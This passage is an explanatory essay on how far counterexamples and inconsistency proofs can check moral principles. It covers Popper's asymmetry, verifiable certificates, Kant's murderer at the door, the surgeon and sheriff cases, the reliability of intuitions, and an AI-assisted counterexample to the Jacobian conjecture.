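# Counterexamples and inconsistency proofs in moral reasoning: how far moral errors can be checked

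## Principles, cases and the claim that refutation is easier to check

Moral reasoning uses both principles and case verdicts. A moral principle is a general statement about which acts are right or wrong, or about what counts for or against them. A case verdict is a moral judgment about one described act or situation, real or imagined. People use each to test the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes that people may give up a moral theory because its concrete implications seem wrong to them on reflection. Such a refutation can look much easier to check than any argument that a principle is true, but philosophers disagree about how far to trust that appearance.

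Take the principle that lying is always wrong. A man hides in a friend's house from a pursuer who means to kill him. The pursuer comes in and asks the householder whether the man is there. The householder cannot keep silent, because the pursuer will kill him too unless he answers yes or no. A confident "no" would probably save the friend. The principle implies that the householder must not say it, and few readers can accept that.

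Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, traces the murderer example to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and then to Augustine, who gave it a formal shape. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant used it against "a German philosopher" who supposedly held that lying to the murderer would be a crime. According to Timmermann, Immanuel Kant had published no such claim, but he accepted the view as his own. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant argued that truthfulness in statements one cannot avoid is an unconditional duty, whatever harm comes of it, and that exceptions would destroy the universality that makes something a principle.

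The dispute involves three statements: (1) every lie is wrong, (2) the householder's "no" is a lie, and (3) the householder's "no" is not wrong. The first is universal, meaning that it covers every member of a class. The three statements cannot all be true, so they are inconsistent. Someone who accepts (2) and (3) has to reject (1), and for that person the story is a counterexample, a case to which a principle applies and for which it gives a false result. Kant kept the principle (1) and rejected the verdict (3), which philosophers call biting the bullet. Larger sets of moral commitments can also be inconsistent, sometimes without their holder noticing, and a short proof can reveal the conflict.

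### Popper's asymmetry

The asymmetry claim holds that refuting a moral principle is easier to verify than establishing one. The logic behind it is best known from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper wrote that we may not conclude that all swans are white, however many white swans we have seen. One black swan is enough to show that not all swans are white. Universal statements never follow from singular ones (statements about one particular thing), but singular statements can contradict them. Refutation relies on *modus tollens*, the rule that a theory is false if it implies a false result. On Popper's account, passing tests gives a theory only temporary support, since the next test may overthrow it.

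The pattern carries over to ethics with little change. A thousand wrongful lies would not prove that lying is always wrong, because the next lie might be permissible, and one permissible lie would refute the rule. Tooley's lecture notes *The Method of Counterexamples* move from swans to moral rules in the same way, but point out a difference. An imaginary pink swan does not refute the claim that all swans are white, whereas an imaginary lie can count against a moral rule, because such rules often cover possible acts as well as actual ones. Critics therefore have an endless supply of cases, but nobody can prove the rule by checking every possible lie.

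Popper's asymmetry depends on the form of the statement, though, and it reverses for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". A single unicorn would establish the statement, but no search can definitively refute it, because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. "Some lie is permissible" has the same form, and a critic of the ban on lying has to establish it, because refuting "every lie is wrong" means establishing "some lie is not wrong". Anyone who refutes a moral principle with a case therefore makes a positive claim about that case.

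In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper conceded that nobody can conclusively disprove an empirical theory. Its defenders can always call the experimental results unreliable, or say that the conflict is only apparent and will vanish as understanding improves. They can also add a convenient extra hypothesis, change a definition, or simply refuse to accept the contrary evidence. None of these moves breaks a law of logic. Popper excluded them with a rule that scientists should adopt no procedure that protects a statement from falsification, and he acknowledged that this rule was a decision about how to conduct inquiry. A defender of the ban on lying can make much the same moves, and a critic who wants to rule them out will also need something besides logic.

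### Finding a flaw and confirming one

An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Popper thought there was no logical method for having new ideas, only methods for testing them once someone had put them forward. Computer scientists have since made a related distinction exact. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the class of problems called NP, for which a computer can quickly recognize a correct solution even though finding one may be very hard. Sudoku puzzles and the factoring of large numbers are examples. To check proposed factors, a computer only has to multiply them, which takes about *n*² steps for two numbers of *n* digits by the school method. Finding the factors of a large number takes far more steps, and with the fastest method known when Aaronson wrote, the number of steps grows roughly as 2 to the power of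 the cube root of *n*.

The factors serve as a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof or an instance, that lets someone else confirm a result without repeating the search for it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) explains the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies 4 and −5 as a certificate. The user confirms that 18 divides both and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of that equation, and so divides 18, which means no common divisor is larger than 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program works or whether it is generally reliable.

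The user does have to trust the check. For one difficult problem in a widely used software library, the description of the algorithm and its code filled 15 pages, and the checking program fitted on one. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify that page formally, they found that it left out a necessary condition. They also needed a separate proof that any certificate passing the check guarantees the answer, because a certificate supports a conclusion only if the argument linking the two is sound.

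Some questions have easily checked certificates for both answers. A program can show that a network is connected by exhibiting a tree of links that reaches every point, or that it is not connected by exhibiting a group of points with no link to the rest. The existence of certificates therefore does not by itself support the claim that refutation is easier to check. Defenders of that claim must show that moral refutations have certificates that moral principles lack.

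Mathematics has a recent example of such a refutation at its best. The Jacobian conjecture, which Gao dates to 1939 in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026), concerned polynomial maps from lists of *n* complex numbers to lists of the same length. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map, is a nonzero constant, then a second polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a map in three dimensions for which this is false. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A brief calculation gives a determinant of −2, and the map sends three different points to the same point, so no map could send that point back to all three.

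Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao counted 1,299 coefficients that had to vanish, against 120 degrees of freedom in a general polynomial of the same degree, and he thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. But *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its machine-checked confirmation to July 20, the same day it gives for the announcement. The confirmation did not require trusting Fable or following its reasoning.

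The story of the murderer resembles this certificate in that a clever critic may take years to think of a good case, but a reader can understand it within a minute. To confirm the counterexample, however, the reader must judge that the householder's lie is not wrong, and has no calculation comparable to the determinant for doing so.

### Why a case verdict has no comparable test

Gilbert Harman began a book on ethics with this difficulty. In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) considered the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than one alive and five dead. The principle seems right for a doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who needs every resource in the emergency room. Harman then supposed that five patients each need an organ, and that a healthy man of the right tissue type is in Room 306 for routine tests. The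 principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs. Surely the doctor must not, so the principle seems refuted. But Harman observed that we have compared the principle only with our feelings about imagined examples, not with the world.

Harman thought we could not do better by looking at real acts, because an act's wrongness does not seem to help explain why we think it wrong. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. The thought is evidence for the proton because the proton helps to explain why the physicist had it. Now suppose someone turns a corner, sees children setting a cat on fire, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain that thought we need the children, the cat, the fire and the onlooker's moral sensibility, but the actual wrongness of the act appears to add nothing. The thought is then evidence about the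 onlooker, and does not seem to be evidence of a moral fact.

This argument assumes that an observation supports a claim only if the claim helps to explain the observation. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that if we reject this assumption, we can hold that moral principles can be tested and confirmed much as scientific ones are. Harman himself allowed that people test principles against particular moral judgments, and that they sometimes keep the principle and put the judgment down to bias. But even if McGrath is right, no agreed observation would settle the dispute between Kant and Constant. Similarly, the doctor can calculate how many patients will live under each plan, but the dispute is over whether the larger number makes the plan right.

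People who cannot run a test themselves usually ask a specialist. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, compares counterexamples with gold. An owner can have doubtful gold tested at an assay office, but can take a doubtful counterexample only to a philosophy department, whose tests may hardly go deeper than first impressions. McGrath, interviewed by Pierson and Gibert in *Are there moral experts?*, defended the possibility of moral expertise but held that moral experts are especially hard to identify. According to Cholbi, they are hard to identify because the conditions for counting as a moral expert depend on moral theory. People who disagree about ethics may therefore also disagree about whom to ask.

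Defenders of the asymmetry claim reply that establishing a principle requires being right about every case it covers, whereas refuting it requires being right about only one, and the critic can choose the clearest case available. Tooley's notes advise students to look for counterexamples that are as uncontroversial as possible. Opponents answer that a verdict everyone shares is still a moral judgment, and that agreement does not test whether it is correct. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a very clear verdict.

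### Three questions about checking

Saying that someone has "checked" a moral refutation is ambiguous, because they may have confirmed only part of it. It helps to ask separately whether the result follows from the view, whether the verdict about the case is true, and how much of the view the refutation rules out.

Whether the result follows depends on whether the case fits the exact wording of the principle. Kant defined a lie as an intentionally false declaration to another person, and the householder's "no" is plainly a lie under that definition. The jurists he mentions added that a lie must injure someone. Constant limited the duty to tell the truth to people who have a right to it, and he denied that anyone has a right to a truth that injures others. Under Constant's rule, the householder has no duty to answer the murderer truthfully, so the case is not a counterexample to it. Once the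 wording is fixed, the remaining steps are logical, and two people who disagree about lying can still agree on them.

Whether the verdict about this case is true depends partly on the facts. Kant objected that the friend might have slipped out unnoticed, so that the lie would send the murderer off to meet him. We can remove this worry by stipulating that the friend is still in the wardrobe. Kant would still hold that the householder must not lie, and more detail about where the friend is would not change his mind, because his remaining disagreement with his critics is moral.

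Even if Kant's critics are right, it is still open how much of his moral theory they have refuted. Timmermann thinks Kant's essay has done more than any of Kant's other works to put students off that theory. Yet he reads the essay as a contribution to the philosophy of law, and he traces its main argument, that lying threatens the possibility of contracts, to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. A reader could reject both that argument and the absolute ban on lying without giving any reason to reject the rest of Kant's ethics. The case of the murderer also doesn't refute the milder rule that lying always counts against an act, though saving a life may count for more. Refutations in mathematics can be limited too. The map that Fable helped to find disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but the two-dimensional case needs a separate argument.

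This matters for AI systems whose moral judgment people cannot grade. Mathematicians could compute the determinant for the map that Fable's work produced, but users have no answer key when an AI system declares an act permissible. They therefore cannot identify trustworthy systems by their record of correct answers. A system that points out a flaw in a moral argument gives users something more definite to examine. How much they must still trust the system depends on which of the three questions they can answer themselves.

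## How a counterexample works against a moral principle

Refutations by counterexample share a form, whatever the principle is about:

(1) Every act of kind F is wrong.

(2) This act is of kind F.

(3) This act is not wrong.

Therefore, (1) is false.

The story of the murderer at the door fits this form, with lies as the kind F. So does the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. Harman set one version in Room 306. In the version in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), the surgeon is so good that transplanted organs always take, and the healthy young man whose organs would save the five patients declines to die for them.

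Critics use the case against act consequentialism. According to Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, act consequentialists hold that it is always right to do what brings about the greater good. A stronger version of the view says that one must always bring about the best outcome, which makes every other act wrong. The argument against the stronger version runs as follows:

(1) Every act that fails to bring about the best available outcome is wrong.

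(2) Sending the young man home fails to bring about the best available outcome.

(3) Sending the young man home is not wrong.

Therefore, (1) is false.

### Checking the surgeon argument

Suppose all three lines are true. Sending the young man home falls short of the best outcome, by (2), so it is wrong, by (1). But it is not wrong, by (3). An act can't be both wrong and not wrong, so the three lines are inconsistent. A computer or a person with no moral views could check this reasoning.

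Anyone using a counterexample needs to make sure that "wrong" means the same thing in the principle and in the counterexample. In *The Method of Counterexamples*, Tooley points out that "adultery is always morally wrong" can mean that nobody should ever commit adultery, or only that adultery always counts against an act. A case of justified adultery contradicts only the first claim.

Line (2) classifies the act, and its truth depends on the details of the story. In a real hospital it would probably be false, because the transplants might fail, the killing might come to light, and frightened patients might stay away from doctors. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a list of details we must add before classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness, implies that the surgeon should operate. The recipients must recover, the source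 of the organs must stay secret, and the surgeon must escape punishment. The surgeon must also know all this with high probability, even though many other people help with the operation.

Utilitarians reply that no surgeon could have good grounds for such confidence, so operating would be too risky by their own standards. The critic can stipulate that this surgeon does know, because whoever invents a case decides its facts.

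But stipulating the facts does not fully establish (2), because "best" is an evaluative word. Kamm assumes that five survivors are a greater good than one, and stipulates that each of the five equals the healthy person in every morally relevant respect. A consequentialist who thinks that a killing makes an outcome far worse than several deaths from illness do could deny (2) and keep (1). The claim "The householder's 'no' is a lie" is much harder to challenge this way.

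Heavy stipulation also makes (3) harder to assess. Readers told that the surgeon is certain of secrecy and success may still judge an ordinary surgeon, who could be certain of neither. *What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that common sense favors killing one to save five once we describe the case suitably. It says the reason real doctors shouldn't kill patients is that doing so would have bad expected consequences. Few of Thomson's readers would agree about the case, but the post illustrates how a new description can change the verdict as well as the facts.

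Line (3) is itself a moral judgment. Thomson reports that everybody she asked said that the surgeon may not operate, but the argument also works with a weaker verdict. Someone who thinks the surgeon may operate but doesn't have to accepts (3), and so rejects the demand always to bring about the best outcome. Refuting Kamm's version of the principle, on which bringing about the greater good is always right, requires the stronger verdict that operating is wrong. It is better to use the weakest verdict that refutes the principle, since fewer people will dispute it.

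Even a convinced consequentialist often doesn't reject (3) immediately, and Tooley explains why in his notes. Most people accept a general moral claim after thinking about only a few kinds of case. If Mary describes an act of a kind that John has never considered, John may find that his own judgment about it conflicts with his principle.

Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, take a similar view of the surgeon case. They think it supplies no data about the world, though teachers often present it as an experiment whose result falsifies utilitarianism. A student may come to class believing that morality requires us to save as many lives as possible. The case draws out a vivid belief about the surgeon that conflicts with that principle. She can discover that she has this belief about the surgeon just by thinking about the story, but that doesn't show that the belief is true.

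### Contradictions inside a theory

Some cases refute a theory without requiring the reader to judge the case. Beck, in *Morals, Metaphysics and The Method of Cases*, distinguishes imaginary cases that draw out our intuitions from those that reveal a contradiction within a theory. Beck's example of the second kind is Thomas Reid's objection to John Locke's account of personal identity.

Reid took Locke to hold that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if, and only if, she remembers what that past person did or underwent. He then imagined a boy whose school flogs him for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a brave officer who captures an enemy flag, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal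 Identity* sets out what follows:

- The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
- The general remembers capturing the flag, so the general is the officer.
- Identity is transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. So the general is the boy.
- The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

Locke's theory, as Reid read it, implies both that the general is the boy and that he isn't. Reid therefore didn't have to decide which is true, and two readers who disagree about the general can still agree that the theory has failed. Locke's own story of a prince whose soul enters a cobbler's body instead relies on readers sharing his judgment. Locke wrote that "every one sees" that the man with the cobbler's body would now be the same person as the prince, but a reader who doesn't see it has no reason to change her mind.

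The surgeon case is like the story of the prince. Act consequentialism implies that the surgeon must operate, and nothing in it implies that the surgeon must not. Its defenders can think the case through without contradicting themselves, so an objection has to bring in a verdict from outside the theory.

The same story can work in both ways, depending on the hearer's views. Suppose someone believes that every lie is wrong and that no act needed to save an innocent life is wrong. If only a lie will save the friend in the wardrobe, her two principles imply both that the lie is wrong and that it isn't. She can see, without any further judgment about the householder, that she has to change at least one of the principles, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

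Even Reid's proof refutes Locke only if it states Locke's theory correctly. An editor's note in a modernized text of Reid's *Memory* suggests that Locke may have offered memory only as one sufficient condition for being the same person, and taken the transitivity of identity for granted. On that reading, the general is the same person as the boy because a chain of memories connects them, and the contradiction disappears. Readers can check Reid's logic quickly, but they have to study what Locke wrote to find out whether the proof refutes him.

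Beck thinks that relying on our reactions to imagined cases is harder to justify in ethics than in the study of personal identity. Our reactions to the prince and the cobbler can show how we use the concept of a person, even if they show nothing deeper. In ethics we want to know what we ought to think about the surgeon, and our reactions help only if they are a reliable guide to moral truth.

### Either the theory is false or an assumption is

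Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, turns this worry into a general argument that counterexamples cannot conclusively refute philosophical theories. Let T be a theory and J a judgment about a case that T implies. Philosophers usually argue that T implies J, that J is false, and that T is therefore false. Mizrahi says they have left out an auxiliary assumption, A, which is that making intuitive judgments about imaginary cases is a good way to find out the truth about the subject. With A included, the argument becomes:

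If T and A are both true, then J.

Not J.

Therefore, either T is false or A is false.

The conclusion is an "either–or" statement, and logic alone does not settle which half is true. Mizrahi takes the pattern from the philosophy of science. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if the Earth went around the sun, the stars would appear to shift position, and nobody could see them do so. Their argument failed because they falsely assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect the shift.

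Sometimes there is good reason to keep the assumption and reject the theory. Once Galileo had convinced his contemporaries that the telescope was trustworthy, they could use what it showed, such as the moons of Jupiter, as evidence against Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy. Mizrahi thinks that anyone who uses counterexamples must defend intuitive judgment in a similar way. This is hard in ethics because there is no agreed independent test of moral verdicts.

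Mizrahi's formula does not quite fit the surgeon argument. Lines (1) and (2) imply that sending the young man home is wrong, without any assumption about intuition. If (2) and (3) are true, then (1) is false, however unreliable intuition may be. The assumption matters when someone asks why we should believe (3). If our only answer is that it seems true when we picture the scene, we can't be more confident in the refutation than we are in that kind of impression. So Mizrahi is right about how much we can justifiably conclude from a counterexample, even though the original argument is valid as it stands.

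Some philosophers would be content with that kind of support. Mizrahi quotes Saul Kripke, who regarded intuitive content as very heavy evidence and did not know what more conclusive evidence one could have. Mizrahi answers that the best method available may still be a bad one. He also objects to the suggestion that only experts' intuitions should count, because it replaces one assumption with another about experts that needs its own defense.

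Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, doubts that philosophers usually rely so heavily on intuitions. He says they can start from verdicts that both sides already accept, and that they typically give reasons for a verdict instead of reporting how strongly they feel it. A critic of the surgeon could cite the young man's refusal and his right to his own body. These reasons help explain the verdict, but they are moral claims too. A consequentialist who doubts that operating is wrong will probably also doubt that the young man's right outweighs five lives.

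Cohnitz adds that how much reliable intuitions matter depends on what a philosopher is trying to find out. A philosopher who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what we think may use a verdict as evidence of those facts, and should worry if people's verdicts vary. One who denies that there are such facts may only want principles and verdicts that fit together, and can treat variation as another inconsistency to resolve. Both can reject the same principle after considering the surgeon case but disagree about what they have discovered.

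### How to build a good case

Because the verdict is the vulnerable part of the argument, much of the practical advice is about making it hard to reject. Tooley's notes describe "doomsday-style" counterexamples, in which obeying a rule would lead to a terrible result, such as an innocent person's death or a nuclear holocaust. These work well against absolute rules. They fail against pro tanto principles, on which a feature always counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other features. A defender of such a principle can grant that adultery would be right if it prevented a nuclear war and still insist that adultery always counts against an act.

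Tooley's notes therefore recommend cases in which there is no strong reason in favor of the act, yet most people wouldn't call it wrong. To find one, the critic lists everything that might explain why such acts are wrong, then imagines a case with none of those features. Adultery may break a promise, deceive a spouse, risk hurting the spouse, or make children suffer. So Tooley imagines a couple without children who give each other permission to have sex with other people at a party. If their adultery isn't wrong, and no great benefit explains why, then the fact that an act is adultery doesn't by itself count against it. Tooley grants that the case won't convince readers who believe that marriage is also a contract with God.

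The same method works against the milder rule about lying, which the case of the murderer at the door did not refute. Players in a card game might make false statements about their hands, as everyone at the table has agreed they may. These statements are lies by Kant's definition, but they betray nobody's trust and no life depends on them.

Stoner and Swartwood set three conditions for a described case to succeed. Most of the intended audience must be able to form a definite belief about it, they must be willing to endorse that belief after reflection, and the belief must actually conflict with the one being challenged. They illustrate each condition with a well-known case that they think fails it.

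A case by Derek Parfit fails because readers cannot tell what to think. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You could save the child by using a stranger named Black as a shield, which would destroy one of her legs. You could also save yourself, but that would destroy her other leg. You save the child and let yourself die. Parfit wanted readers to judge that this is wrong, but also that you have not treated Black merely as a means. Stoner and Swartwood cannot reach a judgment. The case is intricate but omits facts that seem relevant, such as why Black refuses to give up a leg.

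In another of Parfit's cases, readers form a clear belief that they should not trust. A man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone, and suffers from plans he made on other days. He seems irrational, but Stoner and Swartwood, drawing on the philosopher Sharon Street, argue that it is very hard to imagine being this man, and that we may be unable to say whether he is irrational or just callous toward a strangely separate part of himself. They also advise putting little confidence in any verdict that may come from a familiar social bias.

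Most readers would stand by their clear verdict on James Rachels's story of Smith and Jones, but the story does not refute the view it was aimed at. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Stoner and Swartwood reply, following Shelly Kagan, that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all. They cite Philippa Foot's example of a rescuer hurrying to save five people from the tide. Driving past one person who needs help seems less bad than running over someone trapped in the road. The story of Smith and Jones does refute the claim that killing is always worse than letting die. But doctors who accept letting patients die and reject killing them need only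 believe that the difference matters in medicine.

Rachels's mistake is the easiest of the three to detect, because readers only have to compare the wording of the belief with the verdict, whatever they think of Smith and Jones. To detect the other two, they have to examine their own judgment.

### Unrealistic and impossible cases

Philosophers often use extreme cases, and Crain (2023), in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, objects to relying on them. Crain argues that high-stakes dilemmas leave out most of moral life and wrongly present decisions as isolated, uninfluenced and fully self-aware. The people in these dilemmas are also nearly anonymous, so readers fill in the missing details without noticing, and they imagine a typical moral agent who doesn't represent many real people.

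*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) answers that a counterexample tests a belief and isn't meant to model a decision. Stoner and Swartwood compare it to a clinical trial, which can improve a doctor's treatment of patients without resembling an ordinary appointment. One of their examples is Peter Unger's story of Bob, who has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti. Bob can save a child from a train only by diverting the train onto the siding where his car is parked, and he lets the child die. Hardly anyone will face that choice, but a reader who condemns Bob has reason to doubt the everyday belief that morality never demands large sacrifices for strangers.

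This reply is convincing when the target is a universal principle, because a single case within the principle's scope is enough to refute it, however strange the case is. The reply doesn't support using the case as a guide to action. Stoner and Swartwood themselves make this point about the ticking bomb, a story in which only torture can save many innocent lives. The story may refute the claim that torture is always wrong in principle, but they call it an abuse of the case to conclude that governments should have torture available.

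They reply to the objection about anonymity that a reader who pictures George Clooney as the surgeon still judges that killing the young man would be wrong. They also give a surgeon a full biography, including a divorce, two children and student debt, to show how little the surgeon's identity matters. But they report that their students sometimes fill gaps in one another's cases with details from their own experience, and that these details can reverse the intended verdict. They treat this as a defect in the particular case, but it also means that two people who disagree about a thinly described story may be judging different acts.

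Some cases may be impossible as well as unrealistic. Cohnitz holds that a counterexample has to describe a possible situation, but *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues against this requirement. It discusses the utility monster, an imaginary creature that benefits so much more from everything than we do that utilitarianism would require us to give it all we own. The paper argues that this objection would survive even if we learned that such creatures are impossible, because utilitarianism would still treat the wrong kind of situation as a decisive reason. It also describes a theory on which seeing a square circle would justify torturing a child for slight pleasure. That theory seems false, even though nobody could ever see a square circle.

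The paper admits that if the requirement were dropped, critics could invent "deontology monsters", creatures morally obligated to violate people's rights, and use them against any theory of rights. Every general moral theory would face counterexamples of this sort. Particularists, who deny that ethics consists of principles, would welcome that result.

One reason to resist this last step has little to do with possibility. The utility monster's inventor stipulates how much the creature enjoys things and leaves readers to judge whether we owe it everything. A deontology monster's inventor stipulates the creature's obligations, and so stipulates the verdict. An author may settle (2) by stipulation, but an author who could also settle (3) that way could refute any principle.

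### What a reader can confirm at once

Someone new to the surgeon case can confirm in a minute that the three lines conflict. She can confirm (2) almost as quickly once the story fixes the facts, if she accepts the critic's view of which outcome is best. She can quickly confirm that she believes (3), but not that it is true. If she accepts both (2) and (3), she can't consistently keep the principle as it stands. But a reader who doesn't share the verdict, or is willing to give it up, can agree that the argument is valid and still believe that the surgeon should operate.

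## Accepting the counterintuitive result instead of giving up the principle

A critic of act consequentialism argues that the principle is false because the surgeon may send the young man home. A committed consequentialist can keep the principle and reject that verdict, much as Kant kept his principle against lying even when a murderer was at the door. Both arguments rely on the same inconsistency between principle and verdict, so checking the logic won't show who is right.

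People who bite the bullet usually admit that their conclusion sounds terrible. In his essay *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco traces the phrase to soldiers who bit on a bullet during amputations without anesthetic.

### The sheriff and the riot

A famous exchange of this kind began in 1957 with H. J. McCloskey's *An Examination of Restricted Utilitarianism*. McCloskey imagined a sheriff in a place where a rape has stirred up hatred of Black residents. The sheriff can prevent riots in which people would probably die by framing a Black man who is widely believed guilty but who he knows is innocent. Or he can look for the real culprit and try to contain the riots. McCloskey thought a utilitarian who judges each act by its results would have to frame the man, and he counted this against the theory.

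J. J. C. Smart replied in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), using a version in which the sheriff has the scapegoat executed to save hundreds of people from being killed. Like the utilitarians who discuss the surgeon, Smart pointed out that in real life people might discover the plot. But he granted McCloskey that a sheriff could in principle have good evidence that they wouldn't. Smart accepted that a utilitarian ought to act unjustly in that case, and he hoped that it would remain only a logical possibility.

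McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was happy with this answer. Smart objected to the word "happy", because he disliked the result even in his most utilitarian moods. He added that opponents who forbid the sheriff's plot whatever the consequences must also accept an unpleasant result, since they must sometimes choose by far the greater misery, such as the painful deaths of hundreds. When utilitarianism clashed with ordinary opinion, he had tended to think "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness".

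Elizabeth Anscombe took the opposite attitude. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, recalls her remark that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought the judicial execution of an innocent person could be justified, because someone who thinks this "shows a corrupt mind". Smart and Anscombe disagreed about how much weight the verdict on such a case deserves, and neither made a logical mistake.

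### Why a verdict can outweigh a theory

In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) argues for giving moral intuitions a good deal of weight. He calls a moral judgment an intuition if the person doesn't infer it from other beliefs, as when someone thinks about torturing a cat and judges at once that it would be wrong. He doesn't claim that intuitions are infallible. He compares moral theories with physics, which we accept even though it contradicts many beliefs that seem obvious, because it explains and predicts so much and gives us control over nature. No moral theory has comparable credentials, and philosophers don't even agree about what would count in a theory's favor. So when a very compelling intuition conflicts with a moral theory, we have little reason to accept the theory over the intuition.

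McMahan's example is R. M. Hare, who used a version of the Golden Rule to argue that abortion is generally wrong. Hare says the same rule implies that remaining childless is generally wrong too. Readers who learn this ask whether it really matters that a person who never came to exist would have been glad to exist, rather than going back to Hare's earlier books to check his arguments for the underlying theory. McMahan thinks this is reasonable, because nobody can justifiably accept a substantive moral principle before seeing what it implies in particular cases.

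This makes it harder to dismiss McCloskey's verdict just by citing utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that the verdict is true. McMahan himself says that doubts about moral theories give us little reason to trust intuitions.

### Why a verdict can mislead

Some philosophers distrust intuitions because of where they come from. McMahan quotes Peter Singer's suggestion that we should assume our particular moral judgments derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed for survival. McMahan agrees that many intuitions have bad sources. Most white people in the American South before the Civil War found it obvious that slavery was justified, and he attributes this to self-interest. He proposes filtering out the contaminated intuitions before relying on the rest. But people must first recognize the contamination, and the slaveholders' shared interests kept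 them from doing so.

Experiments give another reason to distrust moral intuitions. In one well-known case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just thought about the footbridge, although the order of the cases doesn't affect what is right.

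Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training protects philosophers from this. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they showed moral cases in varying orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and about 2,000 other people, including academics in other fields. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, so the order may have biased both a verdict and the principle that seems to support it. In a 2015 follow-up, they had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issues reduced the effects.

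Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, think these findings justify less doubt than they seem to. They argue that to undermine a large class of moral beliefs, a critic must show both that the beliefs rest mainly on some process and that this process is a poor guide to right and wrong. The order of presentation is plainly a poor guide, but most verdicts are not mainly based on it. They cite a meta-analysis in which roughly 80 percent of moral intuitions stayed the same when the framing, such as the order or wording, was changed. The intuitions that did shift were mostly about tricky cases that people were already unsure about. They know of no experiment in which rewording or reordering led people to approve of poisoning an innocent co-worker.

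Kumar and May say that arguments from evolution have the opposite weakness. Natural selection probably shaped our moral beliefs, but partly by making us care about fairness, reciprocity and other people's suffering, which don't look like irrelevant influences. They think narrower arguments can succeed. For example, if racial bias turned out to drive certain judgments of blame, we should stop trusting those judgments.

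### One strike and out

A verdict that never changes may still be false, since everyone can make the same mistake every time. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) thinks that professional philosophers' verdicts mostly match those of people in general, but he still expects some of these shared verdicts to be wrong. He holds that many of them come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail.

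Williamson imagines scientists who discard a theory forever as soon as anyone reports an observation that conflicts with it. If they found a true theory, they would be in serious danger of losing it to a faulty observation. He calls their method error-fragile, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single mistake can do lasting damage. Repeating an experiment catches careless errors but not a flaw in its design. Similarly, someone who thinks harder about the sheriff may only be applying the same heuristic more carefully.

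A calculation shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose that critics test a true principle against 20 cases, and that the accepted verdict on each case has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. Any wrong verdict will contradict the principle, so it survives only if all 20 verdicts are right:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Critics who treat one contrary verdict as final would therefore reject this true principle about 64 percent of the time. They would keep it 95 percent of the time only if each verdict were about 99.7 percent reliable.

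They could instead wait for three contrary verdicts before rejecting the principle. They would then keep a true principle about 92 percent of the time. But they would also keep a false principle that is wrong in exactly one of the 20 cases about 76 percent of the time.

The verdicts may not be independent, either. If they all come from one heuristic, they will tend to be wrong together. A true principle may then face several apparent counterexamples that seem to confirm one another but rest on the same mistake.

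### Fitting every verdict

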